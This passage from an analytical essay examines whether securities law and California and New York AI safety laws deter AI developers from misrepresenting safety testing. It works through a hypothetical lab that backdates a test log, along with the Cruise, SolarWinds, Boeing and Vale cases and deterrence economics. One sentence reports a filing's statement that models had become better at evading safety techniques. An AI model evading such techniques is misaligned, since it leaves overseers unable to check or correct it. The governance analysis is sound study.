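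The ban matters because few investors lose enough to pay for a securities case alone. In 2024, class-action settlements returned $3.7 billion to investors, while SEC enforcement recovered $345 million, according to *SpaceX’s IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* by Labaton, a law firm that represents investors in such cases. The bylaws don't stop the SEC or New York's attorney general from suing. Manesh wrote that SpaceX had to leave Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, to adopt these rules.

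OpenAI hasn't sold shares to the public, so nobody can sue it under Section 11 yet. In September 2026 it ruled out an IPO that year as its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised concerns about AI safety (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). EconoTimes reported on 1 December that the company expected to go public in the first half of 2027. Its lawyers will then have to decide how to describe the Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit.

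### Warning about something that has already happened

Suppose Lab A releases a model without completing outside safety tests, then writes in its registration statement, "We may be unable to complete outside safety tests before releasing a model." A reader would take "may" to mean that this hadn't happened yet.

In *Rombach v. Chang* (2004), the federal appeals court in New York said that warning about a future risk doesn't protect a company that fails to disclose that the risk has already happened. A judge in an earlier case compared such a warning to telling a hiking companion to watch for a ditch while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away. In 2023, the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue Facebook on a similar theory over misuse of its users' data. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, then dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on it.

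Another appeals court took a different view in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), reasoning that investors read risk factors as a list of what could go wrong, not as a report on the present. Investors have since raised the issue in a suit against Reddit, alleging that the company knew Google's AI summaries were already sharply reducing its traffic but didn't say so. That case was still pending in November 2025.

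The *Rombach* view makes more sense for safety tests, because outsiders can't find out whether the company finished them. A company can avoid the problem by admitting what has happened. In its amended registration statement (*S-1/A*), SpaceX told investors that some of its rockets had already failed, destroying payloads and a launch pad, before warning that others might. Anthropic similarly wrote that its models had become better at evading safety techniques. A broad warning about catastrophic risk would not help Lab A, because it wouldn't disclose that the tests in the system card were incomplete.

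### How much Lab A's investors could claim

Suppose Lab A's shares trade at $100 until a newspaper publishes the real test log, then close that day at $88. Investors can't simply claim the $12 difference, because something other than the lie may have caused part of the drop.

Economists separate the causes with an event study. They first use past prices to estimate how Lab A's shares normally move with the market and with similar companies. If those movements would have cut the price by $2 that day, $10 remains to be explained. They then check whether the remainder could be chance. If news about Lab A alone typically moves its shares by about 3% a day, a 10% fall is very unlikely to be chance. Finally, they remove the effect of other news. If Lab A also reported weak sales that morning, and that explains $3 of the fall, the lie cost investors $7 per share.

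If investors bought 80 million shares after Lab A published the card and still held them when the truth came out, their claim would be $560 million. A federal cap might reduce it. If the shares rebounded and averaged $95 over the 90 days after the article, an investor who bought at $100 and kept the shares could recover at most $5 per share. If every investor had paid $100, the total would be at most $400 million.

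Lab A would argue for a much lower figure, because the price might have fallen by only $1 if it had admitted in the system card that the tests were incomplete. On that view, buyers overpaid by $1 per share, or $80 million in total, and the other $6 of the drop reflects the shock of learning that Lab A had lied and the expected cost of lawsuits. Investors would answer that the faked log showed something true and important about Lab A's managers. Courts have no settled way to separate these effects, and most cases that survive early dismissal settle for a small fraction of what investors claim.

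Section 11 would put buyers in a better position. If they had paid $100 in Lab A's IPO and sued when the shares were worth $88, their damages would start at $12 per share. Lab A would have to prove that the market and the weak sales caused $5 of the fall.

Investors would have a loss to recover only if the price fell on the news, and it might not fall if the model was popular and nobody had been hurt. In that case the SEC could still sue if it could show that the claim was material, but Lab A would use the flat price as evidence that it wasn't.

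### Money for shareholders, not for people in danger

From a safety point of view, securities law compensates the wrong people. If Lab A's model helped someone release a pathogen, the victims could not recover under Rule 10b-5 unless they had also traded Lab A's shares. Even among investors, much of the money only moves from one group to another, because the company pays settlements with its current shareholders' money to compensate people who bought at the wrong time.

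The law also measures danger by its effect on the company. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a disaster bankrupted Lab A, its owners would lose $50 billion, whether the damage to everyone else was $50 billion or $5 trillion. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the S-1 contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

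The criminal trial of Elizabeth Holmes shows how differently the law can treat investors and the public. The jury convicted her on four counts of defrauding Theranos's investors but acquitted her on the counts concerning patients, some of whom had received wrong results from the company's blood tests. Investors had dealt with Holmes directly and could testify to what she told them, while most patients had never met her.

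Even so, investors' suits can benefit the public. Investors' lawyers have the money and motive to uncover internal records, and a possible $560 million claim gives managers a stronger reason to check a system card than a $1 million penalty does. But these suits help only with lies that investors care about, and a company can satisfy securities law by disclosing a danger without reducing it.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't close this gap. Its directors must consider the people its conduct affects, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

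## How do AI safety statements compare with ordinary corporate disclosure?

Accounting rules define what a listed company can report as revenue, an outside auditor checks the figure, and two named executives sign the report. An AI developer reporting on its safety tests mostly defines its own terms, and nobody outside the company has to check what it says. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set deadlines and ban lying, but they don't add the audits, signatures and record-keeping rules that make financial accounts harder to falsify.

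Investors and the SEC have still challenged companies' safety claims about cars, software, aircraft and dams. Most of the claims they challenged used a term with a fixed technical meaning or conflicted with the company's own records.

### Financial reports and safety reports compared

| Feature | Financial reports of a listed company | Safety reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
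| Shared definitions | Common accounting rules define revenue, profit and debt | The laws define catastrophic risk and reportable incidents, but each developer sets its own risk thresholds |
| Outside audit | Every year | None (Illinois will require one from 2028) |
| Certification by named officers | Chief executive and chief financial officer | None |
| Internal controls | The company must maintain them and report on whether they work | The developer must describe its internal governance |
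| Fixed reporting dates | Annual and interim deadlines; usually four business days for major events | A report with each new model, risk summaries normally every three months, and deadlines for reporting incidents |
| Record-keeping | Accurate books and records of transactions | Full versions of redacted documents, for five years |
| Private lawsuits | Investors can sue | Only the attorney general can sue for penalties |

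Suppose a customer pays Lab A $12 million on 1 December for a year's access to its model. Accounting rules require Lab A to spread that revenue over the year, so only $1 million counts for December. Its competitors must do the same, which lets investors compare them. No such rule determines when a test for biological weapons risk is "complete". SB 53 requires each large developer to describe its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it incorporates national and international standards, but it doesn't require any particular standard. If Lab A's managers had cut the test plan from six weeks to two, and the experts had then finished the two weeks, Lab A could have argued that its sentence about completed tests was true.

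Financial auditors don't rely only on a company's ledger. They also ask its banks and customers to confirm the figures. A safety auditor who did the same would have called Lab A's outside experts and learned that they never finished. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to disclose how far third parties took part in its risk assessments, but not to let anyone verify the answer. (A later section looks at proposals for safety audits.)

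Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they have reviewed each annual and interim report and know of no material falsehood in it. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. The certification covers the whole report, so when Anthropic files its first annual report as a listed company, two executives will have to certify anything it says about safety, although nobody has to certify a system card. At Lab A, a required signature might have led an executive to ask who had confirmed the completion date.

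Listed companies must also maintain internal accounting controls, such as a rule that the employee who records a payment can't approve it. SB 53 comes closest to this by requiring large developers to describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry out the framework. Lab A could satisfy that requirement with a safety committee, but a test log that preserved every change would have been more useful because it would have shown the original date.

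The frontier AI laws compare best with ordinary corporate disclosure rules in their deadlines for reporting incidents. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*). SB 53 normally allows 15 days. But neither law sets a deadline for correcting a false system card. Under financial law, a listed company that concludes its published accounts contain a material error must announce within four business days that investors should no longer rely on them.

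The federal duty to keep accurate books covers a company's transactions and assets. Lab A's payments to the outside experts would belong in those books, but the log of the experts' tests probably would not. An investigator might still notice from the books that Lab A had paid for only two weeks of testing. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to keep the full text of what it redacts, but not the test records behind it.

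Some of these differences are reasonable. Accountants took decades to agree on how to measure profit, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. If legislators chose a standard test now, they might lock in a bad one. But this concern applies mainly to definitions and to audits of the risk itself. An executive can certify the date a test ended, and a company can keep the original log, without settling any scientific question.

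### Why "Level 4" was testable and "fully driverless" was not

After a robotaxi from GM's subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, investors in GM sued both companies, alleging that executives had exaggerated how well the cars could drive themselves. According to the investors, Cruise was worth about $30 billion in early 2021, more than half of GM's market value, so a claim about its cars could easily matter to someone buying GM shares.

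Judge Shalina Kumar let part of the investors' case against General Motors proceed on 28 March 2025, according to *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers, Labaton Keller Sucharow. Her opinion, which FindLaw reproduces under the same title, depends largely on the meaning of particular words.

Executives had called the cars "fully driverless". The investors took this to mean that the cars needed no human help, and alleged that Cruise employed 1.5 workers per car, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kumar dismissed the claim because the companies had consistently explained that the phrase meant there was no driver in the car, and Cruise had disclosed that it used remote staff.

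"Level 4" was different because SAE, an engineers' association, defines it in a published scale of driving automation. A Level 4 system must do all the driving under the conditions it can handle, and must bring the car to a safe stop when something goes wrong. The investors alleged that remote staff took over part of the driving 2–4% of the time, and that cars often stalled in traffic until employees came to retrieve them. If so, the cars were not Level 4, although the use of remote staff was consistent with Cruise's other description of them.

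The investors also objected to the claim that Cruise's cars were "safer than a human driver". Kumar dismissed this part of the case because they offered no figures on how safely humans drive. An AI company that calls its model safer than its competitors' models could use the same defense against a plaintiff who had tested only that model.

Other claims failed for lack of scienter. Daniel Ammann, Cruise's former chief executive, had told investors that the cars kept "the human out of the loop". Kumar thought this could be false, but the investors had not linked Ammann to the data on remote assistance. The "Level 4" claim against GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, failed for a similar reason, although she chaired Cruise's board and received quarterly updates. That claim survived against Cruise, its later chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its chief operating officer, Wayne West. Vogt and West had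 allegedly received monthly figures on how often remote staff intervened, and briefings on the most serious safety risks.

Kumar decided only that these allegations, if true, would support a claim, and she awarded no money. In February 2026 she dismissed what remained of the case against GM and its executives, but that ruling did not clear Cruise or Vogt. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reported that GM and its executives had not made the remaining statements, which were about Cruise's readiness to run a commercial business.

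### SolarWinds' promises on its website

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had compromised one of its products, and in October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. The judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He let the SEC proceed only with claims that a "Security Statement" on the company's website was materially false (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*).

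In that statement, SolarWinds said that it enforced the use of complex passwords and gave employees only the access they needed for their jobs. The SEC alleged that the company routinely gave many employees administrator rights, and that one of its passwords was "solarwinds123". Internal messages and reviews allegedly showed that security staff knew of such problems. SolarWinds's claims were specific and described daily practice, so they could be checked against the company's own records.

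Perkins Coie's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* notes that the judge treated the company's other public statements before the attack as puffery. These included general assurances in press releases and blog posts that it took security seriously. He found enough evidence of Brown's scienter and attributed that scienter to the company.

SolarWinds wrote the Security Statement mainly for customers, but that did not protect the company, because investors could also read it on the website. The same reasoning could apply to a system card. But the judge rejected the SEC's argument that poor cybersecurity breached the duty to maintain internal accounting controls, holding that those controls concern only accounting. By that reasoning, Anthropic's duty to maintain accounting controls as a listed company probably doesn't extend to its safety tests.

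The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency said it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The SEC cannot file the same charges again. SolarWinds paid the agency nothing, but it had agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to settle a separate shareholder suit. The 2024 ruling came from a trial judge and doesn't bind other courts, but investors can cite his reasoning against an AI company.

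### Boeing's assurance about the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. A month later Boeing said in a press release that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC (2022), Boeing did not disclose that an internal review had already concluded that the software posed an ongoing "airplane safety issue", or that it had begun to redesign the software.

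Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022) reports that some early drafts of the press release said Boeing was working on a software update. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, complained in an e-mail that the company was spending too much time on defense, and later suggested removing the passage about the redesign. Boeing's share price rose 4.8% after the release.

A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. The next month Muilenburg told analysts there had been "no surprise or gap" in how the plane was certified. By then Boeing's lawyers had shown him an internal chat in which an employee admitted having "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

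The assurance about the plane sounds much like "safer than a human driver", which investors challenged unsuccessfully in the Cruise case. But the SEC charged that Boeing's assurance misled investors because the company had left out its own safety finding, so the agency didn't need to compare accident rates. The SEC also relied on provisions that require only negligence, while the Cruise investors had to show scienter. Because Boeing settled, no judge decided whether its assurance was too vague to count as a statement of fact.

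### Vale's dam certificates

The Brazilian mining company Vale told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" on dam safety and that all its dams had certificates of stability. In January 2019 its dam at Brumadinho burst, killing 270 people. The SEC alleged that the dam had not met international safety standards for years and that Vale knew this (*Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges*, 2023).

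According to Shearman & Sterling's *Brazilian Mining Company To Pay $55.9 Million To Settle SEC Charges* (2023), the SEC accused Vale of using unreliable data to obtain the certificates, hiding important information from the auditors and suppressing the findings of its own experts. Vale denied the allegations and settled in March 2023 without admitting wrongdoing, paying a $25 million civil penalty, $25 million in disgorgement and $5.9 million in interest. Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023) reported that the SEC agreed not to oppose dismissal of the allegations of intentional fraud.

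Vale's case is the closest of the four to Lab A's, because both companies used outside experts to reassure people. But Vale's claim to have the certificates was literally true, and the SEC's complaint was about how Vale got them. Lab A could mislead people in the same way if it gave its experts a version of the model with stronger safeguards than the one it released. Even if the experts finished every test, the system card would still give a false picture of the risk. An outside audit would therefore help only if the auditor could check what the company had handed over.

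In each of these cases, investigators looked at the company's records after a public disaster or security breach. Lab A's model has not hurt anyone, so nobody has the same reason to look at Lab A's records.

### Applying the cases to AI safety frameworks

Frontier AI has no real equivalent of "Level 4", a category that an outside body defines and many companies use. The closest is a numerical limit on a named test, such as xAI's 50% limit on lying in the MASK test. If xAI had told investors that all its models met this limit, Grok Code Fast 1's much higher score would have contradicted the claim as directly as the remote driving contradicted "Level 4", unless xAI had already told them that coding models were exempt.

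OpenAI's "High" level of cyber capability is also a technical term, but OpenAI defines it. The "fully driverless" ruling suggests that a company can benefit from its own definition if it has explained the term clearly and often, as GM's executives did on calls with investors well before the crash. OpenAI's explanation of when "High" capability requires misalignment safeguards helps the company less, because it gave that explanation in response to a watchdog's accusation. A court would probably give more weight to what investors could have read at the time.

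OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a "High" model before release. Whether it has done so is a matter of judgment, so an outsider who disagreed would have a weak case. The Boeing settlement suggests that the case would be stronger if OpenAI's own safety reviewers had recorded that the safeguards were inadequate and the company then told investors that it had sufficiently minimized the risks. It would then have left out a finding that investors would want to know about.

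OpenAI says in its newer framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", a statement that almost nothing could contradict. It would become risky only if an executive turned it into a claim about the past, such as "Outside experts reviewed every model we released this year." Frameworks mostly describe plans, and a company usually risks a securities suit when it claims to have carried them out.

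Pao and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Cooley, draw on the Cruise case to advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public, because a court is less likely to measure it against a technical definition. They also suggest watching for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a testable one. This is sound advice for avoiding lawsuits, but a company that follows it tells investors less that they can check. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, by contrast, require some detail in safety reports.

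### When safety reports contradict investor statements

Investors and regulators can compare those mandatory reports with what a company says elsewhere. Suppose Lab A writes in a summary for California that outside experts have tested two of the five models it uses internally. The same week, its chief executive tells investors, "Independent experts test all our models." The summary would help show that the chief executive's statement was false. If the chief executive had read the summary, it would also help show scienter.

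A company can create such a conflict without planning to lie. In an example from Pao and colleagues, a developer describes an incident reporting system that covers one family of models, and its chief executive later tells investors that the system covers everything customers build with those models. Reporting deadlines can also lead to a conflict. Once the RAISE Act is in force, Lab A might discover a serious incident on a Monday and report it to New York on Thursday. If an executive who hadn't heard about the incident told investors on Friday that there had been no serious incidents, the New York report would already contradict the statement, even though California's deadline would still be more than a week away.

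Connecticut has gone further with a new law that, Pao and colleagues report, requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymous internal reports about catastrophic risk. California's whistleblower rules contain a similar duty. In the GM case, Barra escaped the "Level 4" claim because nothing showed that the damaging facts had reached her. An AI executive who had received quarterly summaries of such facts would find it harder to use that defense.

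A lab's reports to two audiences can differ without being deceptive, because the audiences need different information. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster might belong in a summary for California's emergency officials but be immaterial to the lab's investors.

Investors may also have trouble getting the second record, because they can read a published transparency report but not the confidential summaries that go to California's officials. They may need those summaries to write a complaint strong enough that they can demand the company's files. The SEC can demand documents during an investigation, so it is better placed to find a conflict between the records early.

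A mandatory report also doesn't help if it repeats the lie. Pao and colleagues are partly right to treat Cruise as a case in which the court compared public statements with the regulatory record. Kumar did consider that Cruise had withheld the full video from some regulators, but she relied more on an internal investigation, which found that Vogt knew about the dragging and had insisted on approving anything Cruise told the media. Cruise's first written report to the federal road safety regulator had also left out the dragging. If Lab A's staff copied the backdated completion date into every document they filed, its public and confidential statements would match.

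Liability based on internal records may also discourage employees from keeping honest ones. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* describes an industry fear that the SEC's approach would "weaponize" candid risk assessments and lead security officers to stop writing down the weaknesses they found. An AI researcher might likewise hesitate to write that a model's safeguards were inadequate if the note could be used as evidence against the company. Accounting law limits this problem by requiring companies to keep records. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries and reports, but leave developers largely free to decide what their researchers write down and how long to keep it.

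## Do penalties deter a lie that may never be discovered?

A company that cares only about money will lie if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay in penalties. By that test, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not deter Lab A, which earned $60 million from its early release, even if the state were certain to catch it. Criminal fines, shareholder suits and lost customers could cost Lab A far more, but only if somebody discovers the lie.

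### When a lie pays

The usual starting point is a model that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offense if they expect to benefit from it more than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose.

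A lie is profitable if the gain from it exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment, so to deter the lie, the penalty must be at least the gain divided by that chance. If Lab A would gain $60 million from a lie and is certain to be punished, a penalty of $60 million is enough. If the authorities punish only one lie in three, the penalty must be $180 million, because it must also cancel the gains from the two lies that go unpunished. If they punish one in 20, it must be $1.2 billion.

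| Penalty | Amount | Chance of punishment needed to deter Lab A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| Three violations of SB 53 | $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| 60 violations of SB 53 | $60 million | 100% |
| 180 violations of SB 53 | $180 million | 33% |
| 3% of turnover, if Lab A's is $20 billion | $600 million | 10% |

A court that counted the system card, the launch announcement and an interview separately would find only three violations. To find 180, it would have to count something like copies or readers. The 3% fine is the European Union's maximum, and Lab A would risk it only by giving the false record to the European Commission.

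The true gain from the lie may be less than $60 million. Suppose Lab A could have released the model early, admitted that the tests were incomplete, and lost $10 million in sales as a result. The lie then earned Lab A only $10 million, and a $30 million penalty would be enough to deter it if one lie in three is punished. But if an important customer or Lab A's own safety framework required completed tests, an honest early release may not have been possible.

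Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, base the penalty on harm instead of gain. If the chance of detection is fixed, their ideal fine is the harm divided by that chance. Suppose that skipping the tests added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected harm is $500 million, so if one lie in three is punished, the fine should be $1.5 billion, more than eight times the fine that would make Lab A's lie unprofitable. A fine based on harm is harder to set than one based on gain, because an accountant can estimate what Lab A earned, but nobody can estimate the chance of such a disaster with much confidence.

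### How much corporate fraud comes to light

Nobody knows how many false safety statements go undiscovered. The best evidence on hidden corporate lies comes from accounting. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look closely at the old accounts. Journalists and investors who bet on falling share prices also searched these companies for the next scandal. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, any extra misconduct that surfaced among them shows how much normally stays hidden.

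The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their figures imply that about 14% of the former Andersen clients had to correct more than clerical errors in their accounts, compared with about 5% of the others, so close scrutiny revealed roughly three times as much misconduct. Combining these corrections with frauds that auditors exposed, the researchers estimated that only 33% of corporate fraud is normally detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

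Andersen does not seem to have attracted unusually dishonest clients. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that its clients committed more fraud than other companies in 1998–2000, and the gap between the two groups disappeared in 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded. The one-third estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because the method assumes that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. Most of the frauds were allegations that companies settled without a verdict on intent.

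For AI safety tests, the detection rate is probably lower still. Auditors check large listed companies' accounts every year, and lawyers look for false statements whenever the share price plunges, but nobody routinely checks the log of a safety test. Lab A's lie is easier to expose than most because the outside experts know they never finished. If Lab A had faked a purely internal test, only a few employees might know.

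Companies that get caught don't always pay, either. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 federal enforcement actions over misrepresented accounts that began between 1978 and 2002. The companies themselves paid fines or settlements in only 231 of them, or 39%. If a third of lies come to light and 39% of those lead to a payment, the chance of punishment is about 13%, and Lab A's penalty would have to be about $456 million. The figure is rough because it combines two different samples.

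### What discovery costs a company

The same study suggests that the legal penalty may be the smaller part of the cost. On average, companies lost 38% of their market value as news of their misconduct came out. The researchers attributed about a quarter of that loss to the shares falling to their value under honest accounts, 9% to expected legal penalties, and the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation. Lost reputation here means that investors, customers and suppliers would deal with the company on worse terms. This loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, which averaged $23.5 million.

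If Lab A, worth $50 billion, lost the same share of its value, the reputational damage would be about $12.7 billion. Even a 1 in 200 chance of that loss would outweigh the $60 million gain, so the size of the fine would hardly matter.

Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, although this reasoning implies that accounting fraud should be rare. One explanation they give is that managers who own few of the company's shares may break the law to enrich themselves, even when the company stands to lose. Managers may also underestimate their chance of getting caught. Polinsky and Shavell note that people respond to the chance they perceive, which may differ from the true one.

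Companies that break environmental laws seem to suffer much less damage to their reputations. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that the companies' share prices fell significantly, but by about as much as the legal penalties alone would explain. The study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and had records of fines for 148 of them, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the result and repeated the analysis with newer data. Share prices fell less in the newer data, and the reputational losses were again too small to distinguish from chance.

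The difference probably arises because accounting fraud harms people who deal with the company. Cheated investors can demand a higher return next time or refuse to invest. People living downstream from a polluting factory may never have bought anything from its owner, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

Like pollution, Lab A's lie mostly puts strangers at risk. But Lab A told the lie partly to customers and investors, who rely on its word about other things they can't check. A hospital that learned of the faked test log might also doubt Lab A's promise to protect patient data. In the accounting study, companies that depended more on this kind of trust had larger reputational losses. Lab A would therefore probably lose more than a polluter but much less than a company that faked its profits.

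In an analysis of Indian data law, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds reputational loss to the penalty. In its example, complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year. A company that doesn't comply has a 15% chance of paying a 2.5 billion rupee penalty and losing another 1 billion in reputation, for an expected cost of 525 million. With these figures, complying is cheaper as long as the chance of punishment is above about 3%, so the regulator's main task is to find violations rather than raise the fine.

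By the same formula, SB 53 relies heavily on reputation to deter Lab A. With a $1 million fine and a one in three chance of punishment, Lab A must expect to lose another $179 million if caught, only 0.4% of its value, for the penalty to deter the lie. If no customer or investor cared, the lie would be profitable even if detection were certain.

Whether investors care may depend on whether anyone has been hurt. *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* examined 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost an average of 1.3% of their market value within two days. According to the analysis, the loss grew by about $164 million for each casualty, and by $1 billion if toxic chemicals escaped. Lab A's model has caused no casualties, so investors might treat the faked log as a minor embarrassment.

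### When the harm comes first, or costs more than the company

If Lab A's model helped someone release a pathogen, no fine could undo the deaths. A penalty protects the public only if managers take it seriously when they decide whether to finish the tests, and delay makes that less likely. Boeing paid its penalty over the 737 MAX nearly four years after the press release that led to it. If Lab A discounts future money at 10% a year, a $180 million fine due in four years is equivalent to a $123 million fine today. The managers who cut the tests short may also have left by then and kept their bonuses.

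A company also can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a person with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. His corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, or spend too little on safety, because others would bear most of the possible damage.

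Lab A has the same problem on a larger scale. In the example above, skipping the tests caused an expected harm of $500 million, but the expected loss to Lab A's shareholders was only $5 million. Even if the law held Lab A liable for all the damage and a court was certain to find it responsible, it would profit on average by skipping the tests to earn $60 million.

The prospect of future profits could make a company's owners more or less careful than Shavell's model predicts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that the owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. If accident claims are the main threat to the company's survival, it may take even more care than a company that could pay for all the harm. If the main threat is low profits, it may take less care than Shavell's model predicts.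 An AI developer that expects to fail if it falls behind its competitors is closer to the second case. It may also count on a government rescue, since governments can't credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse.

As a partial solution, Polinsky and Shavell describe penalizing the dangerous act without waiting for the harm. A regulator can fine a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank, whether or not the tank leaks. Such a fine can be much smaller than the damage from a leak because it only has to match the expected harm. Lab A's fine would be $500 million if punishment is certain, or $1.5 billion if one lie in three is punished. Lab A could pay either amount, but not $5 trillion.

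The state bans on false statements already apply even if nobody gets hurt. This makes them well suited to catastrophic risk, but the penalties are too small.

### Whether other liabilities make up the difference

A company deciding whether to lie has to consider everything it might have to pay if the lie came out. For Lab A, that would include more than SB 53's penalty. A New York court could base a criminal fine on what Lab A gained, and the fine could exceed $100 million. Investors might claim as much as $560 million.

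But Lab A would not face all of these costs every time it was caught, because prosecutors would have to prove intent and investors could win damages only if the share price had fallen. Most cases also settle, and Polinsky and Shavell explain that settlements weaken deterrence because a defendant settles only if it prefers that to going to trial. If investors settled for 5% of their $560 million claim, Lab A would pay $28 million, less than half of what it earned.

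Disgorgement would take away the whole $60 million, but it can't deter Lab A on its own unless discovery is certain. If a court took the money one time in three, Lab A would still keep $40 million on average. To remove that expected gain, the court would need to add a penalty of $120 million. In a securities fraud case, the SEC can seek disgorgement plus a penalty as large as the gain, or $120 million in all, which would be enough only if Lab A had at least an even chance of getting caught.

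A court order to change conduct could cost a lab more than a fine. Suppose a court delayed Lab A's next model by the amount of time the lab had saved on this one. If the next model earned money at the same rate, the delay would cost another $60 million. An order to keep a tamper-proof test log would make it harder to lie again, but it would cost little and so add almost nothing to the deterrent.

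The threat of prosecution probably does more than any of these remedies to deter the people who would tell the lie. A manager who owns 0.1% of Lab A gains at most $60,000 as a shareholder from the early release, and even a small chance of prison could outweigh that. Polinsky and Shavell argue that prison can be useful when an employee could do more harm than they could pay for, because their employer can threaten them only with financial penalties. But prosecutors would have to prove what each person knew. A manager could demand an early release, never ask how the log came to show completed tests, and leave the employee who changed the date to face the charges.

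Customers and staff may respond without waiting for a court. Researchers who joined Lab A because of its safety work could leave for a competitor, which might hurt the company more than a fine. But customers and staff, like prosecutors and investors, can respond only if they discover the lie. If the chance of discovery is 1 in 100, the lie is unprofitable only if Lab A expects to lose more than $6 billion, or 12% of its value, when caught. If the chance is less than about 1 in 800, even losing the entire company would not make the lie unprofitable.

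### Why legislators can't simply raise the fine

In theory, a huge fine could make up for a small chance of detection. If the state doubled the fine and halved its spending on detection, and so caught half as many offenders, the expected penalty would stay the same and taxpayers would save money. Becker pointed this out, but he also reported that people with judicial experience commonly think changing the chance of conviction affects crime more than changing the punishment.

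Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons not to set every fine at the maximum. People think it unfair to impose a very large sanction for a minor offense, and a corporate fine often falls on shareholders and customers who did nothing wrong. A uniform maximum also gives offenders no reason to stop at a smaller offense. If Lab A already owed $10 billion for changing one date, it would risk no larger fine by inventing a series of tests.

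The Eighth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution also limits penalties by prohibiting excessive fines, and the Supreme Court held in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that the prohibition applies to the states. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country without reporting that he was carrying $357,144 in cash. The Court held that taking all of it would be "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of his offense.

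In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005), California's supreme court told judges to decide whether a penalty is too large by considering the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the penalty and the harm, the penalties under similar laws, and the defendant's ability to pay. A $180 million fine for a deliberate lie that earned $60 million could well pass this test, but a $10 billion fine reached by counting every reader of a system card probably could not.

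The chance of escaping detection isn't on that list. A judge asks whether the fine is proportionate to the offense before the court, while the economic model sets it partly to make up for offenses nobody discovered. The state could argue that Lab A's backdated record made the offense harder to detect and made Lab A more culpable. The state would have a weaker argument against a company that told a similar lie without covering it up.

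### The incentive to say less

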